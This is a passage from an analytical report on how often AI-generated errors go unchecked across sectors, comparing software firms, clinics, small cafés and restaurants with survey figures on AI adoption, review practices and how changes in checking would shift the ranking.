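The difference can outweigh a large gap in use. Suppose a software company accepts 1,000 AI-written changes in a month and 5% are faulty. If tests and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 faults, 5 get through. A clinic hands out 100 AI-written diet plans in the same month, and 20% have an error that matters. If nobody checks them, 20 wrong plans reach patients. The clinic used AI a tenth as often but let through four times as many errors. (These numbers are invented.)

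Software's low rate of unchecked output offers limited protection. Tests catch only the kinds of fault someone thought to test for. If a programmer misunderstands the tax rules and has AI write both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same mistake and pass. Each of the 5 faults that got through could also affect every customer, while each wrong diet plan affects one patient. Software for hospitals or payments should therefore get a higher rating than a photo-editing app.

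### Small organisations without a specialist

A large restaurant chain may employ a dietitian, a lawyer and an accountant, but a café owner usually employs none of them. One San Francisco café owner told reporters she uses ChatGPT to help with staff reference letters and the staff handbook, according to IBTimes Australia. In a chain, someone who knows employment law would probably read a new handbook before staff received it.

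In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small business owners who had taken part in its training programme. Among those who used AI, 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The share who used it for financial analysis and business planning, where errors are harder to notice than in an advertisement, rose from 18% in 2024 to 42%. These owners had sought out business training, so they don't represent small firms in general.

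AI may also replace outside help that used to catch mistakes. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms that frequently use AI estimate saving the equivalent of 16% of their revenue by using it instead of paying for outside help. Bookkeeping is one of the four most common uses. A bookkeeper who prepares the accounts may also notice that a supplier has charged twice. If the owner stops using the bookkeeper and asks a chatbot only to fill in the tax form, no one checks for such errors.

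Restaurants have particularly little money to replace such help. The median full-service restaurant kept 2.8% of its sales as profit in 2024, and 42% of operators said they weren't profitable in 2025, according to the National Restaurant Association.

Small businesses, however, use AI less, so they have fewer outputs to check. In October 2026, about 23% of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 41% of those with 250 or more, according to averages Willison calculated from Census data. This gap depends on the method, since Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* describes AI use as "remarkably consistent across firm size".

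Small firms also seem to keep people involved in decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports on a survey of small and mid-sized EU companies, which found that only 2% of decisions were fully automated. That is mildly reassuring, but a person can make a decision without checking the AI output behind it.

Having specialists doesn't guarantee that anyone checks an AI's output. Deloitte and West Midlands Police both had review procedures, and staff bypassed them. In a café, the person who asks an AI for a recipe may also cook it and hear what customers think, and she can't assume that a colleague in another department has already read it. Her mistakes also reach dozens of people, whereas a chain can repeat an error in every branch.

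None of these surveys compares how many AI errors small and large organisations let through, but the answer probably depends on the type of error. A small organisation is probably at least as good at catching visible errors in work its owner understands, such as a recipe with too much salt. It is worse placed to catch hidden errors in subjects that nobody there knows, such as nutrition or employment law. It can sometimes pay someone who has the missing knowledge, since 14% of the small businesses in the PYMNTS survey said that customers now pay them to fix AI-generated output. But the owner first has to suspect a problem or have a rule about when to ask for help.

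### What would change the ranking

If adoption rose, food service's exposure would probably grow the most in proportional terms. AI use in the information sector can grow only about 2.5-fold from 39.7% before it reaches 100%. The share of restaurants using AI for menus could triple from 7% and still be only 21%. If restaurants checked as little as before, three times as many would be serving food from unchecked menus.

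That growth may take a while. In May, about 14% of retailers used AI and about 17% expected to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Such forecasts were too high in 2023 but have recently been fairly accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% then were, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. Almost half of restaurant operators plan to spend on making kitchens and other back-of-house work more efficient in 2026, though that spending could go to equipment such as ovens rather than AI.

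If error rates fell by the same proportion in every sector, the order of the sectors would stay the same unless people also began to check less. An uneven fall would change the order. For example, more accurate nutrient figures would lower the rating for health administration but not for policing, and tools that can cite only real documents would mostly help law and consulting.

If checking declined, the share of errors missed would rise most in the sectors that now check most. Suppose a software company catches 90% of errors and misses 10%. If it checked a third fewer outputs with the same care, it would catch 60% and miss 40%, four times as many as before. In a kitchen where checking catches only 15% of errors, the same decline would raise the share missed from 85% to 90%.

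Software could therefore move from near the bottom of the table to near the top even if its AI tools stay the same. Human review has already declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied. How much the company's exposure has risen depends on how many of the missed faults its AI reviewers catch.
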